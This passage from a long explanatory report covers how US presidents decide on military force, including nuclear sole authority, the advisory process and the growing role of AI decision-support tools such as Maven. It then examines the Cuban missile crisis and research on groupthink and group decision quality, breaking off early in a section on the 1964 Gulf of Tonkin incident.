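# How presidents decide on military action in AI-assisted crises: time pressure, advisers and machine recommendations

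## Who decides, who advises and where machines enter

The president of the United States commands the country's armed forces and decides whether they attack another state. Some of these decisions follow months of planning, but others must be made within hours or minutes. In those cases the president depends almost entirely on information from other people and their instruments, such as radar tracks, satellite images, intercepted messages and a general's estimate of what a strike would achieve. Since the early 2020s, software built on artificial intelligence (AI) has produced a growing share of this information. It sorts intelligence, proposes targets and drafts options for commanders, and someone well below the president usually decides how to use its output.

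The word "crisis" has a fairly strict meaning in the study of foreign policy. In the 1960s, the political scientist Charles Hermann defined it as a situation in which leaders see a serious threat, have little time to respond and are taken by surprise. Time is the hardest of these to pin down, because it depends on what the leader wants to do. Decision time runs from when a leader learns of a problem to the last moment a given response is still possible. Given the same warning, a president who wants to launch missiles before incoming warheads destroy them has minutes, while one who is willing to retaliate later from submarines may have days.

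### Conventional force

The Constitution splits the power to make war between Congress, which declares war, raises armies and writes the rules for them, and the president, who is commander in chief. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), an order runs from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the head of a combatant command, a four-star officer who controls forces from several services. There are eleven such commands, most of them covering a region such as the Middle East. Congress established this chain of command in 1986, after a failed hostage rescue in Iran and the deployment of Marines to Beirut. Some observers blamed the problems in both operations on confusion over who was in charge.

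The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, is not in the chain of command. Under the U.S. Code, a president may send orders through the chairman, and the defense secretary may ask the chairman to oversee the combatant commands, but this oversight confers no command authority. The chairman can advise, question and warn, but cannot countermand an order. The Code also specifies that the chain applies "unless otherwise directed by the President", so a president could legally bypass a defense secretary who stood in the way.

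A president does not have to approve each strike. Combatant commanders use their forces within their assigned mission, and in an ongoing war their staffs choose most of the targets.

Congress tried to recover some control after Vietnam by passing the War Powers Resolution in 1973 over President Nixon's veto. The resolution requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities and to report within 48 hours of doing so. The fighting must stop after 60 days unless Congress has declared war, authorized the action or extended the period, with up to 30 more days for a safe withdrawal. The text recognizes only declared wars, specific authorizations and emergencies that arise from an attack on the United States or its forces as grounds for sending forces into hostilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution*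 (2025) points out that this is hard to reconcile with some people's reading of the 60 days as permission to fight any war for that long.

In a crisis that lasts only hours, the duty to consult Congress is the only limit that could matter before the first shot, and its wording lets the president judge when consultation is possible. The other limits take effect after the order and constrain the president only weakly, as the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026 has shown. The Trump administration argued that a ceasefire on April 7 had ended the hostilities before the 60 days ran out. In a discussion summarized in Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution*, Tess Bridgeman, a former deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council (NSC), called this implausible because a naval blockade and exchanges of fire had continued. Congress can also direct a withdrawal by concurrent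 resolution, which doesn't need the president's signature, but administrations of both parties have held that procedure unconstitutional. According to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*, the White House disputed the validity of one such measure after Congress adopted it in the summer of 2026, and the Senate rejected another in November, 51 to 48.

### Nuclear weapons

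The president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent, a power that officials and scholars call sole authority. According to a Congressional Research Service brief, neither the military nor Congress can overrule such an order, and the president may use nuclear weapons first.

The rule requiring presidential authority began as a restraint. *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle's history of launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, shows that Harry Truman played little part in the order to bomb Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, drafted the directive, and the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved it. It provided for further bombs as soon as the project had them ready. Groves later described Truman's role as "one of noninterference". On August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported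 that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. George Marshall, the chief of staff, replied by hand: "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." That day Truman told the cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. Japan had also just offered to surrender, which must have influenced him. Knight-Boyle suspects that Truman was also reacting to being left out of the earlier planning, though the evidence for that is mostly the defensive tone of his memoirs.

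Three years later, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the defense secretary wanted the armed forces to take custody of the bombs, but Truman refused. He did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. The weapons had no locks, so anyone who held one could set it off. In September 1948 the NSC adopted NSC-30, a paper that reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. The Pentagon restated the rule as recently as 2024.

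Once the Soviet Union could attack by surprise, the rationale for sole authority changed, and officials defended it as the quickest way to respond. Dwight Eisenhower thought even that was too slow, so he gave some commanders permission in advance, a practice called predelegation. Instructions he approved in 1959 allowed certain officers to order nuclear use in response to a major attack if they had no time or no means to reach the president. McGeorge Bundy, John Kennedy's national security adviser, warned in January 1961 that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian military action could therefore start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Until 1968, the standing orders also provided for an automatic full strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Lyndon Johnson cut back these orders. Better warning and communications helped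 later presidents reclaim the authority, and the last formal advance grant of it appears to have ended in 1992.

Peter Feaver, a political scientist and former NSC official, distinguishes cases where the military wakes the president from cases where the president wakes the military. The nuclear command system exists for the first kind. Warning crews report a launch, and an emergency conference begins. The president normally joins after senior officials have looked at the evidence, but in a massive surprise attack the duty officers would probably connect the president at once. The head of Strategic Command, the combatant command for nuclear forces, briefs the strike options. The defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, if they can be reached, add what they are asked for. The president might have less than ten minutes to decide. The Pentagon's command center can then send the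 order within a minute, and land-based missiles, which cannot be recalled, can launch about two minutes after it arrives.

When the president contacts the military first, there is no such deadline, and the people on the line have time to ask why. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, considers an unprompted order the least likely scenario and stresses that officers must obey only legal orders. This offers only limited reassurance. According to the Congressional Research Service, doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. The president has no legal duty to consult anyone, though members of Congress have introduced bills that would restrict the first use of nuclear weapons.

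Nuclear states differ in who can order the use of nuclear weapons. The British prime minister and the French president each decide alone, much as the American president does. India and Pakistan give the decision to councils chaired by their prime ministers, and Pakistan's includes the service chiefs. In Russia, the president, the defense minister and the chief of the general staff all have launch communications equipment, and outside experts disagree about whether the president needs the other two to cooperate in a launch.

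### The advisory process

After an event, officials normally use meetings, staff papers and reviews to inform and challenge the president before a decision. This advisory process centers on the National Security Council (NSC), which Congress created in 1947 to bring the departments' views on security to the president. The NSC has its own staff in the White House.

An issue usually starts with a working group of officials from the State and Defense Departments, the Joint Staff and the intelligence agencies. They establish what is known and draft the first options. A committee of deputies, the second-ranking officials of each department, then checks the options for weaknesses, asking what the adversary would do next, which allies must agree and whether the forces are in place. Cabinet members meet next, often without the president, to find out where they disagree. The last stage is a meeting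 with the president, who should by then have a short list of options, a recommendation and an account of who objects to it.

Military options reach the president by a parallel route. A combatant commander's planners write them, the Joint Staff reviews them and the defense secretary takes them to the White House. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs is the president's principal military adviser and must pass on the other chiefs' dissenting views along with the chairman's own advice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on the Defense Department. Lawyers at several levels check whether an attack is necessary, whether it distinguishes military targets from civilians and whether the expected civilian harm is out of proportion to the military gain.

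Officials do most of this work for nuclear strikes years ahead. According to Knight-Boyle, the NSC staff convenes a working group to draft the president's guidance, which the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn into more detailed instructions. Planners then match weapons to targets while lawyers check the results. This process produces the book of strike options that travels with the president. Jimmy Carter found an early version too dense to use in a hurry, so officials simplified it, and a military aide to Bill Clinton later compared it to a "Denny's breakfast menu". A president can also ask for an option outside the book. Planners can improvise a small strike fairly quickly, with a faster legal review, but a large one with new objectives would take more time than a crisis allows.

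Each layer in this process removes detail to keep the information manageable for the next, and doubts are among the easiest details to remove. In a fast crisis, one phone call replaces several layers. A president can also bypass the whole process, since no statute requires an NSC meeting before the use of force and the NSC staff has shrunk considerably since 2025.

### Where software enters

A decision-support system is software that analyzes data and offers assessments, targets or courses of action, which a person then accepts or rejects. Its output becomes a machine recommendation when it reaches the person who must decide. The International Committee of the Red Cross notes in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* that these tools do not make decisions but often significantly influence the people who do. Keeping a human in the loop, which means requiring a person to approve an action before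 it is carried out, does not remove that influence.

The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System. According to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), systems of this type take in many kinds of data, generate information for a particular user, let users build their own displays and reports, automate steps that follow a decision, share one picture among many people and feed other military systems directly. With Maven, 20 people in an Army corps did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003, though the ratio is rough because the comparison spans two decades and very different circumstances. By early 2026, every combatant command had Maven licenses.

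Software now contributes to a president's decision at several stages, starting with warning. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch and automatically send the data to ground stations. Warning crews compare it with radar, which works on a different physical principle, before they state how confident they are. Most of this predates modern AI. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, notes that the current modernization of nuclear systems mostly replaces analog equipment with digital, and names early warning, nuclear planning and the merging of intelligence data as the likely uses for machine learning.

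The clearest uses of the software are in intelligence summaries and target lists. Maven combines imagery, sensor reports and position data, stores the targets that staffs are developing, and sends fire orders to artillery units once a person has approved them. Air campaign planners use less of this kind of software. They handle hundreds of targets in a 72-hour cycle and have recently coordinated the list largely in spreadsheets and slides, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would like software to replace.

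The next step is recommending courses of action. A system might alert a combatant commander to unusual behavior by an adversary, estimate the risk and suggest ways to deter it. Software can also draft the advice itself, producing situation updates, mission reports and orders. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, reports that federal agencies are trying out generative AI, which can write text, for their own work.

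Hardly any of this reaches a president in the form the software produced. An analyst writes a sentence about enemy intentions based on a convoy the software flagged, a planner builds an option on that sentence, and the defense secretary presents the option aloud. These steps give several people a chance to catch a mistake, but they also hide where the claim came from. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once ran Project Maven, the program behind the system, sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its formal launch decisions. He worries about AI's indirect influence, because leaders may not know that it has shaped their view of events. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Existing rules leave much of this unregulated. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that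 the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision support.

People can misjudge a machine by trusting it too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when it is wrong, or to miss what the machine did not flag. A duty officer shows it by believing a false missile track, or by overlooking a real ship because the screen stayed blank. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output when it is right. Both definitions depend on whether the output is true, which nobody in the room may know at the time, so whether someone agrees with the machine is not enough to show whether their judgment is sound. CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that stressful situations can sharpen such biases. It adds that data about war is scarce and that no system can settle what an enemy will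 do, which better software will not change.

### Three failures and five questions

A decision on force can go wrong even when the equipment works and the law is clear. Sometimes the president bypasses the advisory process and decides without hearing the facts and objections of the officials entitled to advise. At other times people act without the president because they exceed their authority, were given authority in advance or cannot reach the president.

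In the remaining failure, everyone takes part, but they are overwhelmed because they lack the time, information or capacity to assess what is in front of them. This failure is harder to see because the records can show every required person present and every approval given. Requiring a second official's consent might restrain a president who ignores advice, and locks on weapons can stop a rogue commander, but neither gives an overwhelmed group more time. Getting the extra signature may even leave the group with less time to judge.

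Telling these failures apart in a real crisis takes the same few questions each time:

1. Who held authority over the action, on paper and in practice?
2. How much decision time was there?
3. What did the machine or sensor report, and was it right?
4. Who could object, and did anyone do so?
5. What changed the result?

The last is the most open to dispute, because participants tend to remember their own intervention as decisive, and a crisis may have ended well by luck.

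## The Cuban missile crisis and research on how advisory groups decide

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 has probably done more than any other event to shape ideas about how a president should take advice. The Soviet Union had secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, within reach of much of the United States. President John Kennedy spent six days deciding in secret how to respond and nearly another week in open confrontation before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw them. Kennedy taped many of the meetings without telling most of the people in the room. Historians can therefore follow the argument unusually closely and check participants' later memories against what they said at the time.

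### From an air strike to a blockade

A U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites on October 14. Analysts recognized the missiles the next day, and Kennedy heard about them on the morning of October 16. According to the case study *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, intelligence specialists estimated that the missiles would be ready to fire in about ten days. If Kennedy wanted to destroy them before anyone could launch them, he had about that long to decide.

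Kennedy had warned the Soviets in September against putting such missiles in Cuba. But his national security adviser, Bundy, later wrote that no one had thought about what to do if Khrushchev ignored the warning, in a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books. Kennedy had to begin "almost from a standing start". He gathered a group of advisers that became known as the ExComm, short for Executive Committee of the National Security Council. It included the secretaries of state and defense, the head of the CIA, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and Kennedy's brother Robert, the attorney general. The group could advise Kennedy but had no authority of its own.

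On the first day the group leaned toward bombing. Most of the argument was about whether to bomb the missile sites alone or airfields and air defenses too, perhaps with an invasion to follow. By the end of the first meeting, Kennedy was saying the United States would certainly take out the missiles. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, outlined a naval blockade that evening, but it attracted little support at first.

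If Kennedy had needed to decide on October 16, he would probably have ordered an air strike. But the Soviets did not know that the Americans had found the missiles, and secrecy kept Congress and the press from demanding an immediate response. Kennedy decided to use the time he had, which *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962* describes as a possibly momentous choice.

Over the next few days the advisers worked out that a strike would kill Soviet soldiers and that Khrushchev might retaliate elsewhere, most likely against West Berlin. Several people compared an unannounced attack to Pearl Harbor. Some changed their minds more than once. Bundy argued against any action on the evening of October 18 and for an air strike the next morning. On October 20 Kennedy settled on a blockade, which would stop ships carrying weapons and leave the air strike available for later. He called it a "quarantine" because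 a blockade is traditionally an act of war. On October 21 the general in charge of the Air Force's tactical aircraft told him that even a large raid was not certain to destroy more than about nine-tenths of the known missiles, which removed much of the remaining appeal of a strike.

The group's working methods later became famous. Kennedy missed several of its meetings, and Robert Kennedy wrote that the president stayed away on purpose so that people would speak more freely. That is plausible, but he also had to keep making campaign appearances for the midterm elections so that reporters wouldn't guess something was wrong. In the meetings, officials largely ignored rank. They split into smaller groups that wrote up the strike and the blockade in detail, then exchanged papers and criticized each other's reasoning. The president assigned Robert Kennedy and Theodore Sorensen, his speechwriter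 and close aide, to challenge whatever the others proposed.

Even so, the strain was severe. In 1984 a high official of the Kennedy administration told the political scientist Alexander George that two important members of the group had become passive and unable to do their work. George (1986) writes in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making* that their condition was obvious and others took over their duties. A group that meets for days can cover for a member in this way, but in a ten-minute telephone conference the others may not even notice the problem.

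### October 27

Kennedy announced the discovery and the blockade on television on October 22. Four days later Khrushchev offered in a private letter to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. On October 27 Moscow publicly added a demand that the United States withdraw its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey.

That same day a Soviet air defense unit shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. The ExComm had discussed this possibility, and four days earlier Kennedy had agreed that American aircraft would destroy the anti-aircraft site responsible. He had also authorized McNamara to order the attack if the president could not be reached. The Joint Chiefs now wanted to strike. Kennedy held off and decided to send reconnaissance planes again the next day to see whether they too came under fire.

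Soviet generals in Cuba had ordered the American plane shot down without Khrushchev's approval, but the retaliation plan assumed that such an attack would be a deliberate step by Moscow. If Kennedy had been out of reach or had treated the earlier agreement as binding, the United States might have attacked Soviet troops over a decision their leader had not made. The ExComm had helped write the plan and several members still supported it that afternoon, so the restraint came mostly from Kennedy.

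He also left most of the ExComm, the advisory group best known for its open debate, out of a critical step on the most dangerous day of the crisis. Many of the advisers opposed trading away the Jupiter missiles in Turkey because they thought it would look like abandoning an ally under pressure. That evening Kennedy met with a handful of them and sent his brother to tell the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would be gone within months, provided Moscow kept the arrangement secret. The rest of the ExComm did not know about the offer. Khrushchev announced the next morning that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba. Historians disagree about how much the offer mattered, since Khrushchev may already have decided to give way.

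### What the Americans did not know

The reconnaissance photographs showed where the missile launchers were but not whether nuclear warheads had arrived, so the Americans had to assume, correctly, that they had. But they badly underestimated the other Soviet forces on the island. About 42,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, while American intelligence had estimated roughly 10,000. These troops also had almost 100 tactical nuclear warheads, meant for use on a battlefield or against nearby targets, including the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay. American planes had photographed a short-range rocket launcher that could carry such a warhead, but American officials did not learn that the warheads were there until a retired Soviet general said so in 1992. Many of Kennedy's advisers expected an invasion to follow an air strike, and the invading troops could have faced nuclear weapons on the beaches.

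The president also knew little about what was happening at sea. On October 27 the crews of American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Accounts differ on how close its captain came to firing it. As with the U-2, nobody in the White House could have prevented a bad decision by a few exhausted officers thousands of miles from Moscow.

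These facts came out slowly, and they changed the crisis's reputation. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* describes the first accounts as portraits of a heroic president who made the Soviets back down, followed from the 1970s by insiders' memoirs that still claimed a victory. The confrontation did not end neatly on October 28, as the two governments argued for weeks more about Soviet bombers in Cuba and about inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*. Glaeser (2025), in *Driving Toward Nuclear War*, finds it scandalous that both countries came so close to nuclear war for relatively minor gains, and looks for the cause in how institutions interacted. Good meetings in October do not excuse the earlier decisions that produced the confrontation. According to Dobbs, in *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis*,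 some scholars doubt that the crisis offers today's policymakers much guidance.

The days of discussion almost certainly helped, because they exposed real problems with the air strike that people had missed on the first day. But a single crisis with a lucky ending cannot show whether careful procedure generally leads to better results.

### Groupthink

In April 1961 Kennedy had approved an invasion of Cuba by CIA-trained exiles at the Bay of Pigs, and it failed within three days. Many of the officials who advised him then also advised him during the missile crisis. The psychologist Irving Janis wanted to know why they had done so badly the first time and so much better the second.

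Janis called the first pattern groupthink. In a close-knit group under stress, members value agreement because it reassures them that they are competent and doing the right thing. They begin to treat the group's approval as evidence that a plan will work, and stop testing it. Janis built the theory from four American failures: the neglect of Pearl Harbor's defenses in 1941, the advance into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam. He contrasted these with the missile crisis and the Marshall Plan, the American program to rebuild Europe after the Second World War.

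Janis listed eight symptoms, which *Groupthink Theory* sets out in three types:

- **Overestimation of the group:** members think they cannot fail and do not question the morality of what they are doing.
- **Closed minds:** they explain away warnings together and hold a crude picture of their opponents.
- **Pressure toward uniformity:** people keep doubts to themselves, take silence for agreement and lean on anyone who objects, while some members act as "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information out.

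Janis thought several conditions produced these symptoms, including strong cohesion, isolation from outside opinion, a leader who promotes a favorite answer and the lack of a methodical way to decide. He later added stress, low self-esteem and members who think alike.

George distinguishes two ways a group can silence doubt. It may put direct pressure on a dissenter, which others can see. But members may also depend on one another for emotional support, so that nobody wants to raise a doubt. A rule that lets anyone object does little for a group like the one in Lyndon Johnson's meetings on Vietnam, which participants said felt besieged and protected itself from critical views.

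The theory became far more popular than its evidence justified. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, found that hundreds of publications cited groupthink but only a few dozen had tested it. The original cases are weak evidence because Janis knew how each one had ended and could look for symptoms in the failures. The missile crisis doesn't fit the theory neatly. In an analysis Esser summarizes, the psychologist Clark McCauley split it into two decisions. On this reading, the group first settled quickly on a tough military response, with signs of groupthink and hardly anyone examining whether one was needed, and then deliberated carefully about which one to choose.

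Later tests supported some parts of the theory better than others. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared published accounts of ten cases with descriptions of ideal group types, one of which was groupthink. They agreed with Janis's classification of the original cases and found that faulty structures and procedures were associated with groupthink, but cohesion and a threatening situation were not. The most consistent result in the eleven laboratory studies that Esser reviewed was that groups whose leaders pushed a solution early usually discussed fewer alternatives and used less of the available information. This gives some support to the idea that a leader's absence can help a group's discussion, whatever Kennedy's reasons for his own absences.

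Even the assumption that the symptoms damage performance is uncertain. Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, studied 30 work teams facing impending crises. The groupthink symptoms fell into two clusters, one of which was associated with better team performance, and signs of defective decision-making did not predict performance. A confident team may do well when its task is clear and it mainly needs to act together. Deciding whether to attack another country is a different kind of problem, so this result is only weak evidence against Janis's claims about foreign policy, though it is a reason not to treat every cohesive group as a danger.

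Time pressure also did not predict groupthink in the reanalyses by McCauley and by Tetlock and colleagues. This is only slightly reassuring about nuclear decisions, because the presidents and officials in these cases had days, weeks or longer to decide, rather than ten minutes.

### Multiple advocacy

George treated the problem as one of organization. Officials already disagree because they run different departments and want different things, and a president can use that disagreement. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), George described a system for doing this, called multiple advocacy, with three requirements for the president. Every serious option needs an advocate. Advocates need comparable resources, or the president must compensate for the differences. Someone must also watch for breakdowns in the process and correct them before they affect the choice.

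The second requirement is easy to overlook. An official may have a good argument but no staff to develop it, little standing with the president or no access to the relevant intelligence. If the Pentagon brings a detailed attack plan and a diplomat brings two paragraphs, the president hears both sides but can examine only the attack plan in detail. The same problem would arise if software produced finished military options in minutes while people still had to write the diplomatic ones.

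George proposed that the national security adviser oversee the process as its "custodian-manager". He thought the adviser should not also recommend policies, defend them in public, protect the president's political interests or carry out decisions. Someone who wants a particular outcome has a reason to leave the opposing case weak. Most national security advisers have done several of these jobs at once, and they have usually reached the post by having strong views, so following the proposal would require considerable self-restraint.

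George was skeptical of the simpler remedy of a devil's advocate, a person assigned to argue against the majority. Officials who had watched this under Johnson reported that the group grew used to the dissenter, knew what he would say, and felt better for having heard it. Robert Kennedy and Sorensen were more effective in 1962 partly because they had the president's trust and could question any proposal without having to defend an assigned position.

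George's *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* acknowledges in its notes that its evidence on breakdowns came only from decisions on commitment, intervention and escalation. It adds that short, stressful crises are particularly likely to strain multiple advocacy just when a president needs it most. Informal debate can also favor some advisers over others. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who wanted an air strike in 1962, had great influence in Harry Truman's orderly meetings and disliked the free-for-all of the ExComm.

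### Time and messages in 1914 and 1962

The political scientist Ole Holsti used the summer of 1914 to study how crises affect the people who manage them. After the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne was assassinated on June 28, European governments exchanged threats and assurances for about five weeks before most of the great powers were at war. In *The 1914 Case*, Holsti (1965) used content analysis, which means sorting statements in documents into categories and counting them. He divided the crisis into twelve periods for most of his statistical tests and examined whether leaders paid more attention to time pressure and the immediate future as stress rose. He also looked at how many messages they exchanged and how they saw their own options compared with those of their allies and enemies.

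According to George's account of the findings, the number of messages rose enormously as stress increased. Leaders often disregarded information that didn't fit what they expected or wanted. They worried more about time and thought less about long-term consequences. They also came to believe they had few choices left, while their opponents were still free to stop the war. Holsti thought this made them feel less responsible for their actions, since each government expected someone else to prevent the disaster.

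These leaders had more information every day but were overwhelmed and less able to use it. More messages can make a decision worse if nobody has time to work out which ones matter.

Holsti later compared this with October 1962. American leaders also felt short of time then, but they took steps to gain more of it for both sides. Kennedy, who had recently read Barbara Tuchman's history of the outbreak of the First World War, let a Soviet tanker pass through the blockade without boarding it to give Khrushchev longer to think. *Measuring Affect and Action in International Reaction Models* (Holsti, Brody and North, 1964) found that each side read the other's actions fairly accurately in 1962 and usually answered attempts to slow the escalation in kind.

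Later evidence somewhat qualifies that finding. Neither leader understood everything his own forces were doing, let alone the other's, and American officials misread the shooting down of the U-2. A bigger problem with the comparison to 1914 is that the two crises differed in the number of countries involved, the speed of military mobilization and the existence of nuclear weapons, any of which could explain why only one ended in war. Holsti's evidence from 1914 shows that leaders wrote and reasoned differently as the pressure grew, but it cannot show that this change caused the war.

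Moderate stress makes people more alert and improves their work, but beyond some point their judgment deteriorates, a general finding that George describes as an upside-down U. Under acute stress, people consider fewer options, fall back on familiar solutions and become less willing to hear information that contradicts their views. The turning point varies between people and tasks, so nobody can specify a safe level of stress for a president. Much of the laboratory evidence also comes from students doing fairly simple tasks, usually alone.

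George's discussion of how people recover from a shock is more useful for understanding short crises. A person's first reaction to terrible news may be denial or anger. When China entered the Korean War, Truman at first blamed his Republican opponents, then dealt with the intervention. A bad first reaction does little harm if there is time to recover. Without that time, officials are more likely to apply a prepared plan without adjusting it to the situation. George adds that secrecy makes this worse, because fewer outsiders have examined the plan beforehand. But in 1962 secrecy gave officials time to deliberate, so it can help or hurt depending on how long they have.

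### Does a better process lead to a better result?

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, tried to answer this with more than a few chosen stories. They took 19 crises between the end of the Second World War and 1973 and examined how the president and his advisers had handled each one. For every case they checked for seven defects:

1. Serious gaps in the alternatives considered.
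2. Serious gaps in the objectives considered.
3. Failure to examine the main costs and risks of the preferred choice.
4. A poor search for information.
5. Bias in handling the information at hand.
6. Failure to reconsider options rejected earlier.
7. Failure to work out how to carry out the decision and what to do if it went wrong.

Outside experts rated whether each outcome helped or hurt vital American interests and whether it increased or reduced international conflict. Crises with more defects tended to end worse on both scales. Using outside experts was an important safeguard because the people who scored the process did not also grade the result, but it could not remove hindsight bias altogether. Evidence about the process usually comes from histories, and a historian who knows that a policy failed will look harder for the warnings that officials ignored.

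The sharpest challenge concerned the missile crisis, the best-documented case in the sample. By the late 1980s researchers had transcripts of ExComm discussions, which Welch and Blight introduced to scholars in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, Welch (1989) argued that the sources behind the original rating now looked incomplete. If the rating could be wrong even for this crisis, there was little reason to trust the ratings of the other 18. Welch also questioned the rating criteria.

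Herek, Janis and Huth replied in the same issue of the journal with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1989), which defended their assessment and accused Welch of major errors. Scoring the crisis is difficult partly because terms like "serious gaps" require judgment. The ExComm considered a wide range of responses to the missiles, which suggests a thorough search, but spent much less effort on whether they required a military response at all, which suggests a large omission. Two careful readers can therefore agree on every fact about those meetings and still score them differently. With only 19 cases, a few changed scores could also noticeably change the overall pattern.

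A later study strengthens the evidence for this association. In *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, Schafer and Crichlow (2002) examined 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993, with 21 foreign policy experts rating the outcomes. How the group was organized and how it handled information were both related to outcomes for national interests and international conflict. The circumstances of the decision mattered very little for either the outcome or how well the group handled information.

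This addresses an objection to the earlier study. Easy crises may both allow officials to be careful and end well, so good procedure would look effective even if it had no effect. That explanation is less likely if measured circumstances hardly predicted the result, but the researchers may not have measured whatever made some crises easy. A president's ability might also explain both good meetings and good policies. Neither study can isolate the effect of the process, because no one can assign presidents at random to careful and careless procedures.

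The two studies justify expecting better results from a group that looks for alternatives and takes inconvenient information seriously. They cannot show how much better, or whether adding one rule, such as a second signature, would help. The outcome of a single decision is an especially poor guide to its quality. George separates the two because later events may be impossible to foresee. Kennedy's choice of a blockade was defensible given what he knew on October 20, and it would still have been defensible if a submarine captain had fired a nuclear torpedo a week later.

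### Whose views prevail

*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, published in 2022 by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer and co-authors, reports three large experiments that tested whether groups correct their members' individual biases. The experiments covered three tendencies that can push people toward conflict: assuming that an opponent did harm on purpose, distrusting a proposal because an opponent made it, and gambling to avoid a loss. Groups showed these biases about as strongly as individuals did. Whether a leader decided or the members decided together made no significant difference, and more diverse groups did no better. Because the experimenters controlled who worked alone and who worked in a group, this is better evidence about cause than the historical comparisons. But the groups lacked the expertise and responsibility of real officials. The study also tested only these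 biases, so a group may still catch a factual mistake, such as an overestimate of what an air strike can destroy.

Saunders (2017), in *No Substitute for Experience*, argues that experienced advisers cannot make up for an inexperienced president. A president who knows foreign policy is better able to check advisers' work, and advisers who know this have more reason to gather information carefully when the president delegates to them. An experienced president can also more easily seek out different opinions, and experience affects how attractive a policy seems when it only looks certain.

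Saunders compares the wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, which involved many of the same senior officials. George H. W. Bush had been vice president, CIA director and an ambassador before he became president, while his son, George W. Bush, had been a state governor. Saunders argues that the father's experience restrained the officials, while the son's inexperience made their biases worse. The overlap in personnel makes this a better comparison than most, but it covers only two wars, which were fought for different aims and with the attacks of September 11, 2001 in between.

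A group of political scientists has since examined the question on a much larger scale. They collected records of 2,685 foreign policy meetings that presidents held between 1947 and 1988, and identified 1,134 people who spoke in them. They estimated how hawkish each speaker was, meaning how inclined to favor force, from the speaker's background. To do this, they used a statistical model based on surveys of Cold War officials and experts, which showed which backgrounds went with hawkish answers. This method kept the estimates separate from the advice the researchers wanted to explain, though a person's background is only a rough guide to their opinions.

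In a sample of the meetings, about a third of the presidents' remarks sought information or opinions from someone else, and 64 percent of meetings included some disagreement. The team also recorded 950 decisions about adversaries. Meetings in which hawkish advisers did more of the talking tended to produce more decisions to threaten or confront an adversary. The expected number of such decisions more than tripled from the least to the most hawkish set of advisers. The president's own hawkishness had no consistent relationship with the decisions, but that result is fragile because the data cover only eight presidents.

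The researchers also found that hawkish advisers had about as much influence under experienced presidents as under inexperienced ones. This weakens part of Saunders's argument but doesn't refute it. Saunders is concerned with how well a president supervises advisers and how much risk results. The researchers used meeting records to measure how confrontational the decisions were, and a confrontational decision can still be well informed.

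Presidents choose their advisers and often decide whom to invite to meetings, so a president who already wants to use force might invite people who agree. The researchers tried to rule this out by comparing meetings within the same administration and accounting for the subject under discussion. They also repeated the analysis using only the senior officials of the NSC, whose attendance the president could not so easily manipulate, and the pattern held both in and out of crises. Advisers therefore likely have some influence. However, the records leave out meetings that the president did not attend, and officials might already have agreed on which options to exclude before they met with the president.

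## The Gulf of Tonkin, August 1964: a strike approved on doubtful sensor reports

On August 4, 1964, Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam in response to an attack that almost certainly never happened. His advisers had taken radar contacts, sonar noises and intercepted radio messages as proof that North Vietnamese torpedo boats had attacked two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. The photographs Kennedy relied on in the Cuban missile crisis, by contrast, showed real missiles. Three days after Johnson ordered the strikes, Congress passed a resolution that he used as authority for a much larger war.

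Much of the evidence for this comes from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, a history by NSA staff member Hanyok, draws on 122 intelligence products, while the agency's official version used 15. Hanyok's history appeared in a classified journal in 2001. According to the National Security Archive, the NSA released it in 2005, after The New York Times reported that senior officials feared comparisons with the faulty intelligence on Iraq.

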